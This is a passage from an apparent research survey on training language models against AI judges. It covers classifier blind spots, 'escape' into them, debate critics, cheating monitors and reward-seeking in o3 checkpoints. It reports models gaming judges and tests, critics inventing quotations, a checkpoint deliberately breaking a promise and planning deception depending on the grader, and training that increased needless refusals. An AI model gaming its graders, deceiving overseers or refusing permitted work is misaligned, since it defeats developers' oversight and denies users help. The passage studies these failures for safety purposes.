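| WildGuard | 33 | 1 |

Of Jev's 30 confident misses, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard missed 16. If the judges' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three. Adding either classifier as a second check would therefore still leave about half of Jev's confident misses uncaught.

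*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found even more overlap in errors outside safety. The study compared Jev with three inexpensive language models on rubric criteria that people had also judged. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these may not be real mistakes. On rating scales, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels, which could also happen if the human raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't state.

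With a stricter threshold, Jev confidently passes fewer harmful answers, but so many answers go to the backup judge that most of the savings are lost. At 0.99, Jev confidently passed only 1.9% of the harmful answers, and 63% of all answers went to the backup judge.

The researchers also tried simple tricks, adding an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to 801 harmful answers. These additions reversed at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts of "harmful" and none of the confident ones. The made-up usage policies in the Meta and Yale experiment were a harder test, because the model being trained had learned to fit each one to the request.

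### Share and amount

Offline tests can locate a judge's blind spot, but they can't show whether a policy will move into it during training. Lee and colleagues trained two small policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO for 300 steps, which produced 76,800 answers per run. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts, and for these the basic reward was $1-p$. The rest were borderline or ordinary requests, for which the reward was higher when Jev gave a lower probability that the answer was a refusal. Most runs had no backup judge and used the threshold only to define the blind spot.

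The two reference judges were Qwen3Guard, which scored every answer, and gpt-oss-120b, which scored all the answers to harmful prompts and a sample of the rest. Answers that Qwen3Guard labeled "Controversial" counted as safe, so that the main measurement covered only clear harm.

The study tracks two measures, which it calls the gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate. They are easier to follow as a share and an amount:

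$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful answers}} \qquad \text{amount} = \frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Both count only answers to harmful prompts, and a reference judge decides which of those answers are harmful. The amount equals the share multiplied by the overall rate of harmful answers, so the two can move in opposite directions. Here are two invented ways for a training run to end:

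| | Start of training | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful answers | 150 | 40 | 120 |
| Confident misses | 15 | 8 | 24 |
| Share | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Amount | 1.5% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The share doubles in both endings. In ending A, the policy still became safer, as confident misses fell by about half and all other harmful answers fell by about three-quarters, from 135 to 32. The share rose only because training removed the harm the judge missed more slowly than the harm it could detect.

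In ending B, the policy writes more of the answers that get past the judge. Lee and colleagues call this escape, and it is how a policy games a judge that has a confidence threshold. A developer who tracked only the total number of harmful answers would see it fall from 150 to 120 and conclude that training was working.

The test for escape compares the amount in the first 50 steps with the amount from step 150 onwards. A run passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change is entirely below zero. If it is entirely above zero, the run counts as escape, and the developer should change the judge or the reward. The run goes to the human audit if the interval includes zero or if there is a significant rise according to the second reference judge.

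### What happened during training

Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward, some with an extra reward for helpfulness. Measured by Qwen3Guard, the amount fell in all 11. Seven of the falls were significant, and the other four runs went to the audit. Measured by gpt-oss-120b, the amount fell in 10 of the 11.

The table shows both runs for each of three rewards, all with the Llama policy. Each cell gives the early figure, then the late one.

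| Reward | Share (Qwen3Guard) | Amount (Qwen3Guard) | Amount (gpt-oss-120b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Jev, yes/no | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
| WildGuard's probability | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
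| | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

The second run with Jev's probability resembles ending A. Its share more than doubled while the amount fell by a quarter. The share rose in every run in the table, so a rise doesn't show whether a run went well.

These results are encouraging for probability rewards, but the runs were short. They ended after fewer steps than it took for Su's policy to start gaming GPT-4o or for the gold scores to jump in the Meta and Yale experiment.

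### Yes/no rewards

The yes/no reward was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Nothing else changed, but the amount rose significantly in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points as measured by Qwen3Guard, while the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a developer using only benchmarks would have approved this reward. This is true for HarmBench but less clear for StrongREJECT, their other safety benchmark, where the harm score rose from 0.018 to 0.021 and 0.022. A careful developer might have noticed the rise, but it was small enough to dismiss easily.

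One likely reason for the difference is that a yes/no reward doesn't distinguish between answers that pass. Answers with harm probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.01 all get a reward of 1. With the probability reward they get 0.55, 0.90 and 0.99, so the policy is still rewarded for becoming safer. Training with the yes/no reward moves answers out of the range that Jev labels harmful but doesn't push them further, so some may settle in the blind spot.

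The researchers' explanation is that yes/no rewards give GRPO too little to learn from. All eight answers in a group got the same reward for 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. They add that the remaining groups gave an "oversized" signal because their rewards varied much more (a standard deviation of about 0.41, against 0.06). This second claim is less convincing, since their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should cancel most of that difference.

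It isn't clear how general the effect is. The researchers ran Jev's yes/no reward only on Llama. When they used yes/no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini instead, the amount rose in both Llama runs, though not significantly, and fell slightly in both Qwen runs. They didn't test rewards with three to five levels, so the results don't show how a scheme like TriPlay-RL's would perform.

The rise may also be concentrated in health prompts. When the researchers split the prompts by subject afterwards, the amount under Jev's yes/no reward rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts. The rises of 1.1 and 1.2 points on the other prompts were not significant. However, gpt-oss-120b detected no significant change on the health prompts.

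### Two reference judges disagree about WildGuard

The researchers also replaced Jev with WildGuard and kept a probability reward. Measured with Qwen3Guard, the amount of confidently passed harm stayed flat in both runs. Measured with gpt-oss-120b, it rose in both, and in one run the rise, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant.

Most of the answers behind that rise begin with a refusal and then provide what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers from late in training as unsafe. If gpt-oss-120b's labels are correct, the policy learned a style of harmful answer that both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard tend to pass, and a developer who used Qwen3Guard as the only reference judge would have missed it.

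No person checked these answers, but some other evidence supports gpt-oss-120b's judgment. The StrongREJECT score rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031, the largest increase for any reward tested on Llama. Refusals followed by harmful content could also explain part of the gap between Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o in the tests of Self-RedTeam, another system that trained against WildGuard.

### The human audit

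Two people independently labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, among them 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial.

The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of those 60 answers and 11.1% of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe. By these figures, the reference judge overstated the number of confident misses by a factor of seven to nine.

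The correction is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.21). One designated annotator's label settled the disagreements. If an answer instead counts as harmful when either annotator labeled it so, the figure for the 60 answers rises to 33.3% and the overstatement falls to threefold.

The audit found 10 confident misses. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same single miss. This suggests that even a very capable backup judge would share Jev's blind spot. But none of the 10 answers got a harmful label from both annotators, so the frontier models may have agreed with the annotator who didn't label the answer harmful. The offline test is better evidence of a shared blind spot because it uses 30 misses and existing human labels.

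The backup judge did better on answers where Jev was uncertain. GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful ones in the audit, though it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 and flagged 26%. In training, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the uncertain cases did not clearly improve Llama's safety and led to more needless refusals. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using general-purpose language models to monitor training and leaving them out of the reward.

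The procedure sends runs to the audit when the reference judges can't show whether the amount is falling, but the audit can't show this either, because it covers only the end of training. It also covered just two of the four undecided runs and neither of the yes/no runs. If only about one in nine of the confident misses in those runs was harmful, much of the apparent escape could be borderline answers.

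### When the judge's version changes

A company that sells access to a judge can change the judge while customers are training with it. TypeSafe AI announced in *Jev*, its release note for version 1.14.0, that the name "jev-latest" would point to the new version within a week. Developers could keep requesting version 1.13.0 by number, and TypeSafe intended to give 60 days' notice before formally deprecating it. A training run that requested "jev-latest" could therefore have changed judges partway through.

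After an update to the judge, Lee and colleagues repeat the offline tests, check that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and track new training runs that use the new version. If a developer switches to a different judge, all four stages start again. The researchers did the first three for WildGuard but not the audit.

Rescoring all 4,324 offline answers with version 1.14.0 cost 14 cents. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2–99.3% of answers, depending on the dataset. The new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one, and neither had any confident false alarms, so the update did not fix the weakness.

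The old threshold still met the rule, and the researchers kept it. Choosing a new one from the same 100 answers would have lowered the threshold to 0.86 because of one or two of them. More answers would then have counted as confident, and fewer would have reached a backup judge, without any real evidence that Jev had improved.

They trained Llama with version 1.13.0 and Qwen with version 1.14.0. The amount fell with both, but the policy and the version changed together, so the experiment can't show how the update affected training.

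### Safety gains and needless refusals

Training with Jev's probability as the reward made both policies much safer, for about $2 per run in judge fees. It also made their answers shorter and less helpful. To counter this, some runs also rewarded helpfulness on the borderline and ordinary prompts, using Jev's rating of how well each answer met the request. The table gives both runs' results at the end of training. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, and the last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's.

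| Policy and reward | Attack success, HarmBench | Refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
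| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

With the helpfulness reward, Llama became safer and more helpful than the original model. Qwen became safer but remained somewhat less helpful than its original. It also refused more often on OR-Bench-Hard in all four runs, even though the reward penalised refusals of borderline requests. The researchers list over-refusal as an open problem.

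Two runs per reward are too few to measure effects of this size reliably, because runs that differed only in their random seed often had very different results. Both policies are also small, and training updated only a small set of added weights, so the results could differ for larger models or when all the weights are trained.

Results also varied widely within a run. In one Llama run that used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts as the reward, attack success on HarmBench was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. Lee and colleagues recommend testing several checkpoints in each run, since the last one may be unusually good or bad.

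## Keeping a judge accurate during training: debate and monitor experiments

Tracking a judge's errors lets a developer stop a training run that is going wrong, but it doesn't prevent the judge from getting worse. Two experiments from 2026 tried to limit the damage without retraining the judge. In one, Google DeepMind had a second copy of the policy criticise each answer before the judge decided. The other added a second judge, called a monitor, to look for cheating, and penalised the answers it flagged. Both used tasks with known answers, so the researchers could measure the judge's accuracy throughout training.

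### How debate training works

Debate was proposed as a training method in 2018. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, much as a developer's next model would pass an older one acting as its judge.

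Each debate has four steps:

1. The policy writes a solution to a problem.
2. Another copy of the policy, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and the solution's reward, $r$, is the share of votes in its favour.
4. The critic's reward is $1-r$.

If six of the eight votes are to accept the solution, the solution gets a reward of 0.75 and the critique gets 0.25. Both rewards update the same model, so it learns both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. The reward doesn't depend on the correct answers.

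After training, the developer keeps only the first step. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic exists only to make the reward more accurate. They don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the solutions improve.

### Measuring the judge with MCC

Kenton and colleagues define judge gaming as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. This is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one that guesses, and negative for one that is wrong more often than chance would explain:

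$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{\text{accepted} \times \text{right} \times \text{wrong} \times \text{rejected}}}$$

Here $TP$ counts right answers that the judge accepts and $TN$ wrong answers that it rejects. $FP$ counts wrong acceptances, and $FN$ right answers that it rejects. Under the root are the total numbers of accepted, right, wrong and rejected answers. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers early in training and 1,000 later, with 700 right each time:

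| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted ($TP$) | 630 | 690 |
| Right answers rejected ($FN$) | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted ($FP$) | 60 | 210 |
| Wrong answers rejected ($TN$) | 240 | 90 |
| Share accepted (the policy's reward) | 69% | 90% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The early figure is

$$\frac{630 \times 240 - 60 \times 70}{\sqrt{690 \times 700 \times 300 \times 310}} = \frac{147{,}000}{211{,}941} \approx 0.69$$

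The policy's reward rises by 21 percentage points although the policy solves no more problems, and the MCC falls. The MCC would also fall if a critic persuaded the judge to reject correct answers, so it can be used to detect gaming by either the policy or the critic.

### What debate achieved

When the policy trained directly against the judge, without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. The policy's true accuracy peaked and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

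With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. These are the peak accuracies on problems not used in training:

| Training reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with critic | 74.74% |
| Correct answers | 77.30% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers, since (74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

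The gain is only about two points, and the more useful result is that accuracy held up after the peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method is risky to use if accuracy falls when training runs too long.

In the debate runs, though, the policy also changed more slowly, which could delay gaming by itself. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they can't separate the critic's effect from that of slower training.

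Some evidence suggests that the arguments do matter. The team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge's MCC then held up worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best when the policy could also reply to the critique. With that extra reply, the weakened judge produced a policy nearly as accurate as the normal judge did with a critic alone. (The extra reply also takes up training that would otherwise go to first answers, so slower learning may again be part of the reason.)

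Simpler remedies failed. The policy gamed the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it scored one at a time. Making the policy write its solution in short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper.

Gaming also spread easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data, a policy rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on unseen problems, but a policy rewarded by the judge still got high scores from the judge on them. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. This fits the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, where a wrong answer spread if the checker accepted it on every problem.

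### Does the critic need training?

In preliminary tests at Google DeepMind, debate against a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic, which suggests that the critic has to improve along with the policy. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found otherwise in a 2026 study that simulated training by selecting from many sampled answers. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution.

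On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest raised the score but lowered true accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference to accuracy.

The two results may be compatible. Unlike training, selection can't create a trick that works across questions. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its solutions may not have been under enough pressure for a stronger critic to help. Its main analysis covered only 28 questions, partly because a full set of solutions, critiques and replies cost about $500 per question.

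### The critic games the judge too

In early debate experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques. Their length swayed the judge, so the critic won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. The team then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, and all the successful runs depend on this penalty.

The limit didn't make the critic honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critiques in bold and capital letters insisting that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The critic often invented quotations against the weakened judge. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to attack, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution.

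Some dishonesty from the critic may be tolerable. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment on easier problems in which the critic misled the judge with spurious objections, yet the solutions still became more accurate. This can happen as long as right answers keep winning more votes than wrong ones. Limiting how much the critic can say stops it from overwhelming the judge, but also stops it from explaining a subtle error at length, which is where a weak judge most needs help.

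The judge may be the bottleneck. In a separate test, the team trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the frozen judge of the truth.

### Penalising answers that a monitor flags

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied a more common remedy, a monitor that lowers the reward of any answer it flags as cheating. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a known flaw in the tests, which let the model earn full reward without solving the problem. They ran each set-up ten times. The model ended up cheating in every run without a monitor and in most runs with a standard one.

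The table shows how four judges performed on labelled answers before training. The last column shows how much accuracy each had lost late in three training runs where one of them, Qwen3 235B, supplied all the reward.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Cheating caught | False alarms | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.1% | 84.2% | 11.1% | 34% |
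| Kimi K2.5 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 4.7% | 33% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 30% |

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its accuracy during training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate at first, but GLM 5.1 stayed more accurate when used as the monitor in training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Wong and colleagues found that judges with more general ability tended to stay more accurate, though they tested only four judges. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

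The losses among the other three judges are a problem for anyone who relies on a reference judge, and they fit the Meta and Yale result, where gaming carried over to the gold judge. The estimates are rough because they come from three runs, and the 95% interval for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%. Wong and colleagues say that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better. Adding more judges may not help much. The survey *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

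Part of the lost accuracy could come from a change in the mix of answers. The figures above imply that about 37% of the answers in the first test were cheating. If every late answer were cheating, a judge that still caught 67.3% of cheating would be 67.3% accurate. The change in mix could explain up to half of Qwen3 235B's loss and more than half of GLM 5.1's, but only a small part of the losses for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which caught most of the cheating at first. Reporting the MCC, or misses and false alarms separately, would have made this easier to see.

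### Random and systematic errors

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating and improved the policy's real performance at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

The rewards help explain why. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. When cheating typically began, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. The average rewards were therefore roughly:

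| Monitor | Cheating | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80 | 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B, at its accuracy before training | 1.48 | 1.45 |

With the 90% monitor, honesty pays better. With the 70% monitor, cheating pays more than twice as much, so random errors don't make a weak monitor safe. But the real judge started from a better position, with the two options nearly equal, and still did no better than the 70% monitor. The likely reason is that its errors followed patterns the policy could learn, and so its accuracy fell during training. Random errors have no pattern to learn. (Nobody could use these artificial monitors in practice, because building one requires the true labels.)

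The survey describes the same contrast in the main reward. If a judge's errors are random, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

$$J = 1 - (\text{rate of wrong acceptances}) - (\text{rate of wrong rejections})$$

A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a $J$ of 0.7. A policy trained with this judge still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. In one experiment, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions only lowered a Qwen model's final score on a mathematics test from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped.

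Systematic errors can do more harm even when they are rarer. Egashira and colleagues made an arithmetic checker accept wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, and the policy stopped improving too early. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse, probably because training kept pushing its answers in one direction. Systematically rejecting right answers did much less harm, because the policy learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejections.

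### What the remedies need and cost

As a third remedy, Egashira and colleagues tested replacing the flawed checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving too early, but the runs that had collapsed needed it on every second step.

| Remedy | What it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | A policy that can find errors the judge misses, and limits on the critic | A critique of every answer, and more training steps |
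| Monitor with penalties | A capable second judge, and labelled examples to set its threshold | Another judgment on every answer |
| Occasional true labels | A reliable source of labels throughout training | 12,800 labels per run at one step in ten, or 64,000 at every second step |

The label counts assume 500 steps of 256 answers, as in Egashira and colleagues' runs. A program can easily check 64,000 sums, but people would have to label safety answers.

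Debate needs no labels for its reward, but it can fail if the critic is no better than the judge at spotting errors. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) recommends testing whether the critic is better before using debate on a new kind of task. It also recommends checking that the judge verifies the critic's claims instead of just trusting them. Both checks need some labelled answers.

Training on easier problems is a simple addition to any of these methods. Without a monitor, 60% of Wong and colleagues' runs on easy problems ended in cheating, compared with 100% on hard problems. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a judge's flaws dominated only on hard problems.

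### From mathematics to safety answers

Safety questions have no answer key, so a developer needs human labels to calculate the MCC, and people often disagree about harm. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest treating a more powerful judge's verdicts as the truth on such tasks. The Meta and Yale experiment shows how that could fail, so people would still need to label at least a sample of the answers.

Debate might also encourage over-refusal. If the critic is rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer is harmful, a plain refusal gives it almost nothing to attack, so training would strongly favor refusing. A fairer version would include harmless requests and let the critic object to needless refusals too. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, so we don't know whether this would work.

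They expect persuasive arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on subjective questions. This seems right for disputes about what counts as harm. But some safety questions may be easier to judge than mathematics. In their experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding a flaw in the working wasn't enough, so the judge might still have to solve the problem itself. A safety critic could point to the sentence that gives a dangerous instruction, and the judge could check that the sentence is there. It takes an expert to tell whether the instruction would work, so a weak judge might have to trust the critic on that.

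The monitor results have a little more support outside coding. Wong and colleagues also trained policies to answer patients' questions, with a flawed reward that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Their improved monitor flagged more answers and used a more capable judge, and the training questions were easier. This setup cut the behaviour by 23 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the flaw, with no loss in performance. But the researchers had doctors' replies as a reference for each question and knew which behaviour they wanted to prevent. A safety team often knows neither the right answer nor the kind of harmful answer that its judge will miss. The policies also answered without written reasoning, so the experiment did not test penalties applied to reasoning.

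*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic for tasks without an answer key. The critic earns a reward when it identifies a real weakness and the policy's revision fixes it. This encourages bluffing less than a reward for winning would, but a judge still decides whether the weakness was real, so the critic could learn to game the judge.

Debate also assumes that the two copies of the policy really compete. When Kenton and colleagues told the policy to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. They call this a relatively mild test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model is able or inclined to do this.

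## Models that act on what they think the grader wants

Most of the policies described so far found a judge's flaws by trial and error. Lyu and colleagues' policy, for example, wrote a lone "{", the judge accepted it, and training made that output more common. A model can also learn to work out what earns reward and act on that. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model, which can be a judge or a set of software tests.

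In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text beside the request indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training answers 4.

### How it differs from judge gaming

A coding model might learn to mark difficult tests as ones to skip, without representing the scoring process. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives this as an example of exploiting a flaw without reward-seeking. Conversely, if the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model has no flaw to exploit. It behaves as well as a model that cares about the developer's aims, so training doesn't favor either one.

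A more accurate judge makes a reward-seeking model behave well for as long as the model believes that good behaviour earns reward. The model is still seeking reward, so it may behave badly when it believes that nobody is scoring it or that the grader rewards something else.

A developer who looks only for judge gaming may not notice that a model is remarking more often that it seems to be in a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies part of o3's training in which successful reward hacking stayed very rare. Over that period, the share of transcripts in which the model remarked that a safety test looked like a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though its training had included no such tests.

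A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it is considering the grader. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, where a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading.

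### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The obvious experiment is to tell a model in the prompt what the grader wants and see whether it obeys. This works badly, because the model may disbelieve the claim or treat it as a test. GPT-5.5 did the latter and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs through training instead:

1. They describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite. A language model turns each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals.
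2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each shows the behaviour.
4. The difference between the two rates is the score.

Most of the tests use harmless matters of coding style, such as two ways of building a list in Python, a "comprehension" and a "for-loop". Against users, the score is

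$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

where $f$ is, say, using comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. For averages over several tasks, the researchers use log-odds, so that a behaviour that was already very common or very rare doesn't distort the result.

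The documents describe only what each authority prefers and never show a model complying, because the model might just imitate that behavior. Each set of documents also needs a second authority. In early trials without one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would want to respect EU law, and started using comprehensions. A model whose only goal is to serve users could copy the grader's preferences through the same kind of inference.

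To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the score identified the right authority for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users, though less than the original gpt-oss-120b did. So the score seems safer for comparing versions of one model than for deciding which authority a model follows most.

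### Early and late in o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from an o3 training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws about coding style. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities, three style choices and both directions.

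On average across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more strongly than the early one, whether the opposing authority was users, the leadership or EU law. Preferences between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

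The flat results for the other pairs make it unlikely that o3 had just become more obedient to authorities in general. They don't rule out that later checkpoints learned the documents better, because a model with no preference between users and the leadership would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. The researchers examined this and several other explanations separately and found none that accounted for the rise. Still, all the evidence on how reward-seeking grows comes from one training run.

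### Honesty that depends on the grader

The promise task shows why this matters for safety. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

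| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested the model only in this condition would conclude that more training had made it more trustworthy. In that version of the documents, the leadership wanted the task finished, so even keeping the promise went against what the model had learned about its developer's wishes.

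The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they made the model dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model suffers bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in training and a large one late.

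In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that an honest answer would fail the software tests, describes its plan as "explicit deception" and carries it out.

The o3 that OpenAI released also had safety training, so these figures don't describe it. The study of metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about scoring or oversight from outside the scenario, compared the late checkpoint with the released model. On the report-falsifying test, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for its own sake or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

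It's also unclear what the late checkpoint's ultimate goal was. The model might value reward itself or seek reward to protect some other goal, and the score would be the same in either case. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter who had looked into o3's reasoning concluded that "we can't tell what it is".

### From one exploit to a general habit

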